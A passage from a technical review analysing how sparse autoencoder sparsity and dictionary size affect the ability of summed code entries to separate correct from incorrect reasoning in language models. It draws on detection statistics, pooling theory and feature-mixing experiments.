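| K = 1, the same two entries | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| K = 1, one entry for fractions and one for both together | 0.025 | 0.88 |

Reducing K lowers separability here, as the crowding explanation predicts. Most of the loss comes from dropping a feature. Merging the two features recovers some of it, because the merged entry takes the value 1.41 when both are present. At K = 1, the merged code gives a better score than the separate one, although it is harder to interpret. "Crowding" covers both dropping and merging, which have opposite effects on separability for a sum.

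UniCog may also be less vulnerable to this competition than an ordinary SAE when the error is visible in the sentence. A decoder that has learned some arithmetic can predict the 36 in "12 × 3 = 36" but not the 46 in "12 × 3 = 46", so the code has to supply the wrong digit. The reconstruction loss therefore rewards the encoder for representing this kind of error, but not for representing errors that depend on the problem or on earlier steps.

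### A stable cue and a spread-out signal

The simplified model in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* shows which information a small K removes first. It has one stable component, or cue, of strength a and thinly spread variation of total strength b. The cue could be a word such as "wait" that recurs in worked solutions, and the variation represents the many ways of writing the same reasoning.

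Consider the case where a cue and a spread have equal energy (the sum of squared values), with a = b = 1 and 1,000 spread directions. Each spread direction has a typical value of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The cue is more than 30 times as large, so a Top-K rule almost always selects it first. If the rule also keeps the largest 50 of the 1,000 spread values, or 5%, it retains about 28% of the spread energy. This fraction exceeds 5% because the largest values of a normal distribution hold a disproportionate share of its energy.

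The paper's theorem gives an upper limit of K/n × (2 ln(2n) + 2) on the retained share, where n is the number of spread directions and K is the number kept. With 50 out of 1,000 kept, the limit is 86%, which is correct but loose. The limit is more informative about the trend, since it shows that the retained share goes to zero if K stays fixed while n grows.

An L1 penalty removes much more than the Top-K rule because it also shrinks the values that survive. When the penalty is set so that the same 5% of spread values survive, the cue keeps 94% of its strength, but only 1.3% of the spread energy remains. UniCog avoids this extra loss by using the Top-K rule.

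Losing energy is still not the same as losing separability. Suppose the cue is identical in all sentences, and the spread is 10% stronger in incorrect ones. Summing the absolute values gives approximately the following results:

| Spread values kept | Spread energy retained | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 2.52 | 0.63 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 28% | 0.37 | 0.12 | 3.1 |
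| 10 | 8% | 0.09 | 0.045 | 2.0 |

A code with 50 values loses 72% of the spread energy but less than a quarter of the d-prime, because the gap and the random variation around it both shrink a great deal. This supports the claim that a code can be too small, but the loss is gradual and becomes severe only when K is a tiny fraction of the directions. If the cue differed between correct and incorrect sentences and the spread did not, a small K would help, because every further entry would only add noise to the sum.

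The model assumes that the directions are at right angles to each other and that the dictionary already matches them, and it leaves out training. The paper uses the model to motivate its experiments on reasoning features, but does not establish whether signals of correctness resemble the cue or the spread.

### One active entry and an unlimited dictionary

A small K with a very large d leads to a different failure. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with K = 1 and unlimited entries can reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate entry for each possible activation. The code then works like an index number, and they call the result "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

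The sum of such a code can also fail to separate correct from incorrect solutions. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to unit norm before encoding it. If the dictionary directions also have unit norm and one of them matches each activation exactly, the single active entry always has the value 1. Correct and incorrect solutions of equal length then get the same total, and the AUC is 0.5 despite perfect reconstruction. A probe would do little better on new solutions, because it needs a learned weight for each entry and some of the active entries would be absent from its training data. UniCog doesn't scale its inputs this way, but the example shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee separability.

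Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose ruling out such solutions by counting the bits needed to describe a code. If K of a code's d entries are active, each active entry takes about log₂ d bits for its position and B bits for its value, so the total is at most about K × (B + log₂ d). For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

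For the extreme case with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper multiplies 7 by 1,999 although its formula adds them. The correct total is 2,006 bits, which is still more than the ordinary SAE needs but much less than the raw activations need. The comparison also favours the SAE, because its reconstruction is imperfect and the other two are exact.

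Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that, at a fixed reconstruction error, the description was shortest with an intermediate number of active entries. Codes with few active entries and a large d stored nearly whole digits, codes with many active entries and a small d stored small fragments, and codes in between stored pen strokes. This is the closest any of these theories comes to the peak that Liu and colleagues report. But the result concerns description length, and d had to change along with K to keep the error constant, whereas Liu and colleagues apparently changed one size at a time.

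### When enough dimensions are enough

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove what happens to learned representations above and below a capacity threshold. In their setting, an unknown invertible function turns n hidden variables into the data. An encoder with m outputs and a linear readout learns to predict labels, which depend on n′ independent directions in the hidden variables.

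If m is at least n′, every optimal encoder represents those directions linearly, apart from components that the readout ignores. If m is smaller, the best encoder is generically nonlinear, and the hidden variables can no longer be recovered by undoing a linear mixture. The proofs rest on four general assumptions:

- The function from hidden variables to data is continuous and invertible, so the data lose nothing.
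- The true label probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of the hidden variables.
- The encoder is continuous and feeds a linear readout followed by a softmax.
- Training finds the best possible solution for the whole population of data.

The result for insufficient capacity also assumes that the hidden variables vary continuously over a region, so it does not cover data made up only of exactly sparse vectors.

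Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold on artificial data with n′ = 8, using encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 outputs. With fewer than 8 outputs, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one in all three types of data. With 8 or 10, both were almost perfect. Ten outputs did no worse than eight, so the results show a threshold rather than a peak. The theory therefore offers some support for the idea that a representation can be too small, but none for the idea that it can be too large.

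The theorem is less closely connected to UniCog than the word "capacity" suggests. The quantity m is the number of dimensions in the dense representation, which is 896 in UniCog's encoder for every K and d. The theorem also concerns an encoder trained to predict labels, whereas UniCog's encoder is trained without labels for whether a sentence is correct. If its task doesn't require information about correctness, sufficient capacity doesn't guarantee that the encoder will preserve that information.

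Another theorem covers recovering sparse variables from fewer dimensions, which is what SAEs are meant to do. If at most k variables are active at once, recovery is unique when every set of 2k columns in the compressing matrix is linearly independent. A space of 896 dimensions allows at most 896 independent columns, so the guarantee can't extend beyond k = 448. UniCog's default K of 512 is above that limit, but this doesn't make it too large, since K is a setting and k is the number of variables present, which nobody knows. If a sentence did involve 512 separate variables, though, this theorem couldn't guarantee that the code identified them correctly.

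Even where the guarantee holds, learning the dictionary without labels is harder than the theorem suggests. In Zhou and Klindt's experiments, the average correlation between learned and true variables was about 0.86 when only one variable was active at a time, and fell markedly as more became active. When they supplied the true variables during training, sparse recovery was nearly perfect at every sparsity level they tested. The compressed representation therefore contained the information throughout, but the unsupervised search failed to find the right dictionary.

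## Theory of adding up many dimensions

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy at large K and large d to signals that become "excessively dispersed across latent dimensions" and count for less in the total. Their score divides that total by d, but d is the same for every candidate solution, so the division can't change the ranking, and dispersion could lower accuracy only through noise.

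### How separable a sum is

Suppose s of a code's K active entries are informative, meaning that each is larger by δ, on average, in incorrect solutions. The other K − s entries have the same average in both groups. Every active entry also varies from one solution to the next with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. The mean totals of the two groups then differ by sδ. Independent variances add up, so the total has variance Kσ² and standard deviation σ√K. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

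d-prime = sδ / (σ√K)

The latent size d doesn't affect separability directly. With K fixed, a longer vector only contains more zeros, which add neither signal nor noise. A larger d can therefore lower separability only by changing what the K active entries contain, for instance by splitting one feature into several entries that may not all fit among the K.

Dispersion in the literal sense doesn't lower a sum's d-prime either. Whether one entry shifts by 16 or 16 entries shift by 1 each, sδ is 16 and d-prime is the same. Spreading a signal matters only if some of the pieces become too small for the Top-K rule to keep. Extra entries that vary without carrying any signal do lower d-prime.

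### When more active entries help

The effect of K depends on how many informative entries come with each increase. The table shows d-prime under three assumptions about s, with δ = σ = 1 and the AUC in brackets:

| K | s = 16 | s = K/32 | s = 16K/(K + 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.41 (0.84) | 0.35 (0.60) | 0.28 (0.58) |
| 256 | 1.00 (0.76) | 0.50 (0.64) | 0.33 (0.59) |
| 512 | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.35 (0.60) |
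| 1,024 | 0.50 (0.64) | 1.00 (0.76) | 0.33 (0.59) |

If s stays at 16, each doubling of K divides d-prime by √2. The dispersion explanation requires this fall at large K, but the same fall also makes K = 128 the best of the four values by a wide margin. If the informative entries are the largest ones, d-prime peaks at K = 16, far below any value Liu and colleagues tried.

If one entry in 32 is informative at every K, the signal grows in proportion to K while the noise grows only in proportion to √K, so a larger code is always better. In the earlier calculation with a stable cue and a thinly spread signal, every spread entry carried a little of the signal, and d-prime was similarly still rising when the code kept all 1,000 of them.

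A peak within the tested range requires the number of informative entries to level off while each new entry keeps adding noise. The last column assumes s = 16K/(K + K₀), which approaches 16 as K grows and is half of that at K = K₀. Substituting this into the formula gives

d-prime = 16√K / (K + K₀)

which is highest at K = K₀. The table uses K₀ = 512, UniCog's default K.

The peak in d-prime is shallow. Halving or doubling K lowers d-prime by 6%, and changing K by a factor of four lowers it by 20%. Reducing K from 512 to 128 lowers the AUC from 0.60 to 0.58. Detecting that difference would take about 3,500 correct and 3,500 incorrect solutions for each code with independent samples, or fewer if both codes scored the same solutions. The difference would be very hard to see in a vote on 30 AIME problems.

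More generally, the peak lies where a 1% increase in K raises s by 0.5%. With 16 informative entries among 512, going to K = 1,024 improves the sum only if at least 7 of the 512 new entries are informative. This is a modest requirement, although the Top-K rule selects entries by size, regardless of whether they are informative. Small entries probably also vary less than large ones, in which case the noise grows more slowly than √K and even fewer new informative entries are needed.

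### Noise that entries share

Entries in a real code don't vary independently. A long sentence, for instance, may strengthen many of them at once. If every pair of active entries has correlation ρ, the variance of the total becomes

Kσ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair of entries, but at K = 512 it multiplies the variance of the sum by 6.1. With 16 informative entries, the correlation lowers d-prime from 0.71 to 0.29 at K = 512 and from 0.50 to 0.15 at K = 1,024.

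Shared noise also limits the benefit of adding informative entries. If one entry in 32 is informative, d-prime levels off at 0.31 instead of growing without limit, because for large K both the gap and the noise grow in proportion to K. Where s saturates with K₀ = 512, the peak moves from K = 512 to about K = 136. The position of a peak therefore depends as much on how the entries vary together as on how many carry the signal, and the UniCog paper reports neither.

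Shared variation affects a vote when it occurs between candidate solutions to the same problem, as with differences in length or wording. If a hard problem strengthens every entry in all of its candidates equally, their ranking stays the same.

### Sums, maxima and ideal weights

Spreading a signal across more entries leaves their sum unchanged but greatly affects other ways of reducing a code to one number. The next table divides a total shift of 16 among different numbers of entries, with K = 512 and independent noise of standard deviation 1. The ideal weighted sum weights each entry in proportion to its shift, which requires knowing the shifts.

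| Informative entries | Shift of each | AUC of the sum | AUC of the maximum | AUC of the ideal weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

The maximum works well when the signal is concentrated, because the largest of 512 noise values is usually only about 3, and a shift of 4 or 16 stands out. When the shifts are small, the maximum mostly reflects noise from uninformative entries. So if larger codes spread the signal over more entries, the maximum should lose accuracy quickly as K or d grows, while the sum should lose little from the spreading itself.

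Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, consider n independent measurements. Either all of them are noise from a standard normal distribution, or a small fraction of them have a higher mean. They ask when a test can tell these two cases apart without knowing which measurements have shifted. The fraction is n^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer signal. The shift in the mean is √(2r ln n), so a larger r means a stronger signal.

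For β above 1/2, they prove that Fisher's method, a classical test that adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails as n grows if the shift is at most √(2 ln n). The reason is the same as in the formula for d-prime. There are n^(1−β) shifted measurements, which is fewer than √n when β exceeds 1/2, so the noise in the sum outgrows the signal.

The best possible test succeeds if r is above the following boundary, and no test succeeds below it:

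- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

A test based on the maximum needs r to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β. It is as good as any test when the signal is very rare (β of 3/4 or more), but needs a stronger signal than the best test when β is lower. At β = 0.6, for example, it needs r above 0.135, while the best test needs r above only 0.10.

Higher criticism reaches the best possible boundary over the whole range without knowing β or r. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results at the 5% level among 250 tests. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and keeps the largest excess:

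HC = maximum over α of √n × (share of tests significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

For weak signals, counting the measurements above twice the shift is most informative. Measurements that large are rare whether or not they are shifted, but shifted ones make up a much larger share of them than of all measurements.

The table row with 16 entries shifted by 1 corresponds to β = 0.56 and r = 0.080. The boundary for r is 0.056 for the best test and 0.111 for the maximum, so in the limit of large n, higher criticism would succeed while the sum and the maximum would fail. At K = 512, however, the sum is still competitive. The number of entries above 2 (twice the shift) averages 11.6 without a signal and 13.8 with one. This gives a d-prime of about 0.6, compared with 0.71 for the sum. Even a test given the exact size and frequency of the shifts, but not their positions, would reach only about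 0.9. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed near the boundary can become enormous.

Higher criticism would also be harder to apply to a sparse code than to their measurements. It needs a p-value for each entry, and therefore the entry's distribution in correct solutions, which someone would have to estimate from labelled examples. An entry's strength may also be both higher on average and more variable in wrong solutions. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes results for shifted measurements whose variance differs from the rest, a difference that can abruptly change what is detectable.

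### Average and maximum pooling

Computer vision researchers faced a similar choice in pooling, which combines the values of one feature at many places in an image. *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (Boureau, Ponce and LeCun, 2010) compares taking the average with taking the maximum. Its analysis applies most directly to pooling one code entry over the sentences of a solution, and only by analogy to summing different entries.

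They start with a binary feature, present at each place with probability α₁ in one class of images and α₂ in the other. Averaging over P places leaves the gap at |α₁ − α₂| and shrinks the standard deviation by √P, so more places always help. The maximum is 1 if the feature appears anywhere, and its gap is

|(1 − α₂)^P − (1 − α₁)^P|

A feature might be present at 1% of places in images of one class and 0.5% in the other. For a single place, the gap between the classes is 0.005. Over 138 places, the feature appears at least once in 75% of images of one class and 50% of the other, so the gap is 0.25. Over 1,000 places, it appears in nearly every image of both classes, and the gap falls below 0.01. The gap does peak at an intermediate number of places, but this peak results from taking the maximum over places and depends on how many are pooled. The best number is larger for rarer features, and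 in the binary codes studied, features are rarer when the dictionary is larger.

The peak in their experiments was small. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, maximum pooling with 256 codewords scored 30.4% at 256 places, 32.7% at 512 and 31.7% at 1,024. The spread between runs was 1.3 points or more. Average pooling rose from 28.6% to 32.4% over the same range.

For sparse codes with continuous values, which are closer to UniCog's, Boureau and colleagues found no peak. They model the values with an exponential distribution and show that maximum pooling keeps improving with P, though more slowly than averaging. (They write that the standard deviation of the maximum grows like √log P. Their variance formula actually simplifies to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which levels off at 1.64, so the maximum does somewhat better than they state but still falls behind the average.)

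The exponential model can also represent errors that increase all the active entries. If each of the 512 active entries has a mean 10% higher in incorrect solutions and the entries vary independently, their sum separates incorrect from correct solutions with an AUC of 0.94, while their maximum has an AUC of only 0.65.

The maximum has an advantage when an entry varies in frequency as well as strength. Boureau and colleagues suggest this is one reason maximum pooling sometimes did better in practice, since a changing share of zeros disturbs the average more. The three entries that Liu and colleagues singled out fit this pattern, as they were stronger but less often active in wrong solutions.

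All these models predict that the sum and the maximum will perform differently, whether the signal is concentrated in a few entries or spread over all of them. In UniCog, the two performed about equally well. This may be entirely because weighted voting is insensitive to the difference, but a shared factor would also explain it. If the overall strength of a code varies by 20% between solutions of equal correctness, and errors raise it by 10%, the same exponential entries give an AUC of about 0.63 for the sum and 0.60 for the maximum, because both mainly follow the shared factor. In that case the signal is already present in every entry, so spreading it over more of them would make little difference.

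Liu and colleagues could test this by comparing how the sum and the maximum rank the same candidates. Closely matching rankings would point to a shared factor. If the rankings differed but the votes came out the same, the better explanation would be that the vote is insensitive to those differences.

### Learned weights and the peaking phenomenon

A plain sum uses no labelled examples, but a classifier that learns its weights from them faces an additional problem. With a fixed number of training examples, its accuracy first rises as it receives more measurements and then falls. Researchers in pattern recognition have known this since the 1960s as the peaking phenomenon.

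In his classic analysis, *On the mean accuracy of statistical pattern recognizers*, Hughes (1968) divided the possible measurements into cells, used a limited sample to estimate how often each class falls into each cell, and averaged the accuracy over many possible classification problems. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, his accuracy curves have a maximum because finer measurements produce more cells and leave fewer examples to estimate each one.

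Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, showed that the peak in Hughes's analysis came from comparing statistically incomparable models. Hughes averaged over a different set of problems for each number of cells, so he was not adding measurements to the same problem. The comparison between values of d in UniCog has a related weakness, because the shorter code is not part of the longer one.

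In *A Problem of Dimensionality*, Trunk (1979) constructed two classes for which each new measurement helps tell them apart, but less than the one before. As described on 37steps, measurement i has variance 1 in both classes, and its mean is 1/√i in one class and −1/√i in the other. As the number of measurements grows, the classification error tends to zero if the means are known, but to one half if the classifier has to estimate them from examples.

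The approximate error rates for this example are below, with the estimates based on 50 labelled examples. The last column gives the result for a plain sum:

| Measurements | Known means | Means estimated from 50 examples | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 25% | 2.4% |

Each estimated weight contains a small random error. The signal in later measurements is so weak that this error soon outweighs it, and with 10,000 measurements the accumulated errors dominate the score. The plain sum has no weights to estimate, so it has no peak. It does need the right signs in advance, which in UniCog corresponds to the finding that reasoning errors raise activation.

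Trunk's peak depends on the order in which the measurements are added. 37steps shows that the peak largely disappears when the order is random or based on how well each measurement performs in the training data. Giving the weaker measurements less influence also removes it.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, prove a more general result about noise accumulation. They analyse a classifier that weights each measurement by the estimated difference between the class means and ignores correlations. With N training examples in two equal groups and p independent measurements of variance 1, its separability on new cases is approximately

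d-prime = S / √(S + 4p/N)

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the true means. The term 4p/N is the accumulated estimation noise. If p grows much faster than S², the classifier ends up guessing.

In one simulation, about 90 of 4,500 measurements differed between the classes, and each class had 30 training examples. Using all 4,500 measurements gave an error of 25%. Using only those ranked highest by a t-test reduced the error to as little as 1.3%. When a rule chose the number of measurements automatically, it kept 30 on average and the error was 1.5%. Projecting the data onto a random direction gave an error of 49.9%, so a linear score is useless unless its weights are related to the signal.

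According to the formula, a larger latent size can directly lower the AUC. Suppose a code has 16 informative entries, each shifted by one standard deviation, so that S = 16, and a probe learns a weight for all d entries. With 200 labelled solutions, the AUC would be 0.82 for d = 7,168, 0.74 for d = 14,336 and 0.68 for d = 28,672. With 20,000 labelled solutions, it would exceed 0.99 at all three sizes. UniCog's vote uses no learned weights, so this effect cannot explain its decline at large d. It could affect Yang and colleagues' method, which takes its voting weights from a trained probe.

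A peak can also come from how researchers evaluate a classifier. In *A Pitfall in Determining the Optimal Feature Subset Size*, Reunanen found that a smaller set of measurements often appears better only because it was chosen and tested on the same data. UniCog's default K and d may carry the same risk.

### Cross-talk between overlapping directions

The formula for d-prime treats σ as given. Interference between overlapping features, also called cross-talk, is one source of noise. UniCog is exposed to this because its encoder computes all d entries from the same 896 numbers.

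Two random directions of length 1 in a space of m dimensions have a dot product that is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√m. If k features are present with strength 1, the reading of another feature therefore contains k small contributions with random signs. Their variances add up to k/m, so the noise has a standard deviation of about

√(k/m)

For m = 896, the noise is 0.19 with 32 features present, 0.38 with 128, 0.76 with 512 and 1.07 with 1,024. A feature that is present has an average reading of 1, so with 512 features the noise is about three quarters as large as the signal.

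Such noise affects which entries the Top-K rule selects. In a code with 14,336 random directions and K equal to the number of features present, the selection would contain roughly the following:

| Features present (= K) | Cross-talk noise | Correctly selected |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.19 | 30 (95%) |
| 128 | 0.38 | 65 (51%) |
| 512 | 0.76 | 140 (27%) |
| 1,024 | 1.07 | 266 (26%) |

A trained encoder can do better by assigning directions with little overlap to features that often occur together. Raising K does not add features to a sentence. If a sentence contains 32 features and K is 512, the other 480 active entries in this random code are all cross-talk. They average only about 0.42 each, but together they add about 200 to the total, while the real features add 32.

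*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of these readings for random directions. For a given activation vector, the readings of absent features are independent normal values whose standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length. A sum made up mostly of cross-talk therefore largely measures the length of the activation vector. This may explain the shared factor discussed above, because a longer vector raises the sum, the maximum and the L2 norm together. Comparing UniCog's score with the length of the encoder's 896-number output would show whether this happens in practice.

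The readings of the features that are present have correlated noise. Li and colleagues give a variance of (k + 1)/m for each reading and a covariance of 1/m for each pair. With 512 features, the correlation is only 0.002, but it doubles the variance of the sum of the readings to 2k²/m, because every overlap between two features affects both of their readings. The noise in the sum grows in proportion to k, so doubling the number of features halves d-prime instead of dividing it by √2. For a fixed gap of 16, d-prime is 2.6 with 128 features, 0.66 with 512 and 0.33 with 1,024.

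Shared readings also make errors occur in clusters. Li and colleagues study a layer that must determine, for every pair of features, whether both are present. When the total number of features is vastly larger than k, keeping the expected number of errors near zero takes twice as many dimensions as getting every output right with high probability. The difference arises because a few unlucky inputs each cause many errors.

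The estimate √(k/m) describes typical inputs. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as the square of k to cover every possible combination of features, including those whose overlaps all push a reading in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) treats the directions and the features as random, so most of the interference cancels. The typical case is more relevant here because a few bad combinations would matter little for a score averaged over many solutions.

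A better arrangement of directions can reduce cross-talk only slightly. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the lower limit for the average squared cross-talk between two features, when a linear readout has to recover F features from m dimensions:

(F − m) / (m(F − 1))

For F = 14,336 and m = 896, the limit is 0.00105, compared with 0.00112 from the simple estimate 1/m. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) multiplies this limit by the number of active features and their mean squared value to get the total noise variance for one reading. With 512 features of strength 1, the standard deviation is 0.73, compared with 0.76 from the simple estimate.

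Borobia and colleagues found that random directions reach the limit almost exactly with the best linear readout. Trained dictionaries did slightly worse, with average squared cross-talk between 0.6% and 20% above the limit in 40 published decoder matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model were within 0.7% of the limit, so the excess comes from what the original model had learned. These figures average over all pairs of features, whereas the noise in a real code depends on which features occur together.

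The excess changed with the layer but not with the size of the dictionary. The limit hardly depends on F once F is much larger than m. With 512 features present, the minimum noise is 0.71 for d = 7,168, 0.73 for d = 14,336 and 0.74 for d = 28,672. Doubling UniCog's latent size would raise the cross-talk in each reading by less than 2%, far too little to explain a visible fall in accuracy.

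## Experiments on what sparse autoencoders learn

The formulas for sums assumed that what each entry represents is fixed, but an SAE learns this during training, and it can change with K and d. Several researchers have trained SAEs at different settings and inspected the entries. None of them measured how well a code separates correct from incorrect reasoning, so any effect on a score like UniCog's has to be inferred from their results.

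### Too few active entries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check each entry against the true features. Their smallest test has five features at right angles in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present in 40% of inputs, so an average of 2 are active per input. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four.

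The experiments used a variant of the Top-K rule that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so K need not be an integer. With K = 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With K = 1.8, training started from the correct solution but moved away from it, and the dictionary entries for the other four features each took on part of the first feature. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were present, these entries took on a negative part of it. When the features were uncorrelated, no mixing occurred. Below K = 1.7, the dictionary entries hardly resembled the true features.

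A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. The autoencoder recovered the features exactly at K = 11, but at K = 5 every entry mixed features, and the mixing was worst in the entries for common features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised K from 2 to 11 during training, many entries stayed wrong, whereas lowering it from 20 to 11 still led to the correct features.

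This mixing is the experimental result closest to the crowding that Liu and colleagues propose. Its effect on a sum would depend on which features are mixed in. Suppose 128 active entries include one for a common feature, such as the presence of an equation, and the other 127 each respond to it at a tenth of full strength. An equation would then raise the total by almost 14 instead of 1. If equations are equally common in correct and incorrect solutions, this is noise shared by all the entries, which harms a sum more than independent noise does. But if the common feature were a sign of error, mixing would amplify the signal, and a small K would help.

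### Why reconstruction error can favour the wrong dictionary

Mixing lowers the reconstruction error for the same reason as the merging that Mencattini and colleagues analyse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate it with two features, A and B, each of strength 1. A occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with B in another 40%, and the remaining 20% contain neither. The code has two entries, but only one can be active at a time. The first two rows below are their figures, and the third follows from the same arithmetic:

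| Directions of the two entries (scaled to length 1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| A; B | 0.40 |
| 0.6A + 0.4B; B | 0.15 |
| A; A + B | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the highest error, as it did with 50 features. At K = 5, the trained SAE with mixed entries had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to five active entries, had an error of 4.88.

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against active count and preferring the lower curve. In this test, that method would favor the mixed dictionary over the correct one whenever K is less than 11. So even if Liu and colleagues had reported a low reconstruction error at UniCog's smaller settings, it would not rule out mixing.

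Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is unstable whenever some inputs contain more than K features. Their proof implies that any two features that sometimes occur together should mix positively, but uncorrelated and negatively correlated features did not do so in the trained SAEs. The proof probably differs from the experiments because it leaves out the offsets b and c. An offset can supply the average value of a missing feature, so mixing helps only if the entry predicts a departure from that average.

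### Too many active entries

In the test with 50 features, K = 18 also produced mixed entries, although many others stayed correct. When K exceeds the number of features present, an SAE can rebuild one feature from two entries that point 30 degrees to either side of it. Each entry then needs a value of 0.58, and the error is still zero, so the training loss does not favor a single clean entry. This is both mixing and scattering, but it would barely change a plain sum, because the two entries add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

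Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a toy model that has to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature is present 5% of the time, and each counts 10% less in the training loss than the one before. The model represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, which all had less than a tenth of the first feature's weight in the loss.

This loss occurred in the model's own eight dimensions, before Bal trained any SAE, so no choice of K or d could have recovered the ten features. UniCog's encoder could similarly lose a sign of faulty reasoning in the 896 numbers that precede the code.

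Bal next trained Top-K SAEs with 128 entries on the eight-dimensional activations. A feature counted as recovered if its direction, or the opposite one, had a cosine of at least 0.90 with one of the decoder's directions. The figures are averages over three training runs:

| K | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
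| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

An average input contains about one of the 22 features, so all four values of K exceed the true number of active features. Reconstruction improved 34-fold from K = 4 to K = 13, but feature recovery fell sharply.

The size of that collapse is doubtful. When Bal retrained the same configuration with fully deterministic software, the SAE with K = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%. Bal writes that the qualitative finding held even though the exact counts changed, but 82% is far outside the spread of the original three runs (±6 points). The SAE with K = 4 again recovered all 22 features, so the lower K still has a small advantage.

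A matching direction also doesn't guarantee that the entry responds to the feature. In the retrained SAE with K = 4, two of the 22 recovered features never activated their matching entries. Each pointed almost exactly opposite to another feature. The SAE had learned one entry for each pair, and the ReLU allowed that entry to activate for only one of the two features. If the blocked feature were a sign of error, someone inspecting the decoder would count it as recovered, but its entry would add nothing to a sum when the error occurred.

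### Estimating the right K for a language model

Nobody knows how many features a real activation contains, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indicator that can be computed without knowing that number. They use the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. If two directions each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine is 0.09, while random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Mixing features should therefore raise the average. With the 50 artificial features, the average was lowest at the true count of 11 features per activation, and the minimum stayed near 11 when the features were represented in only 40 dimensions.

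They then trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, the average cosine had a clear minimum. For one layer of Gemma, it rose sharply at low K but was nearly flat over a long range of higher values. In both models, the sharp rise began just below K = 200, and small probes on the code also worked best at about that value. Most of the published SAEs they checked have an active count below 100, so they conclude that these codes are too sparse.

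Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the indicator is better at ruling out a K that is much too low than at finding the best K. Different entries may also need different values of K. In Gemma, some entries appeared cleaner at K = 750 than at K = 200, while others appeared more mixed.

Codes with far fewer active entries did best on a different test. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for entries that detect the first letter of a word in published SAEs for Gemma. The best ones were in codes with 25 to 50 active entries for the first half of the model's layers, and 50 to 100 for the second half. They warn against treating these ranges as optimal because the results varied by letter. Even so, if the best K differs this much between first letters and the average cosine, the best K for a sign of faulty reasoning could differ from both.

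The best K also depends on d. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 entries on the 50 artificial features, the best K fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. This complicates a test that changes one setting at a time. If the same held for UniCog, K = 512 might suit d = 14,336 but be too large for d = 7,168, and this mismatch would lower accuracy at the smaller d.

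The indicator doesn't apply to UniCog because it requires one fixed direction per entry, and UniCog's transformer decoder, unlike a linear decoder, doesn't have one.

### Entries that are active much of the time

A high active count is not necessarily a fault, although an entry that responds to a large share of inputs is hard to interpret. In the test with five features, every feature was present in 40% of inputs, so an entry should have been active that often, and forcing it to be active less often caused the mixing.

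Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue the same for language models in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took a model's activations, removed the directions that dense entries represent, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Far fewer dense entries appeared, which suggests that they come from the activations rather than from an accident of training. Some dense entries tracked a token's position in the text or its part of speech.

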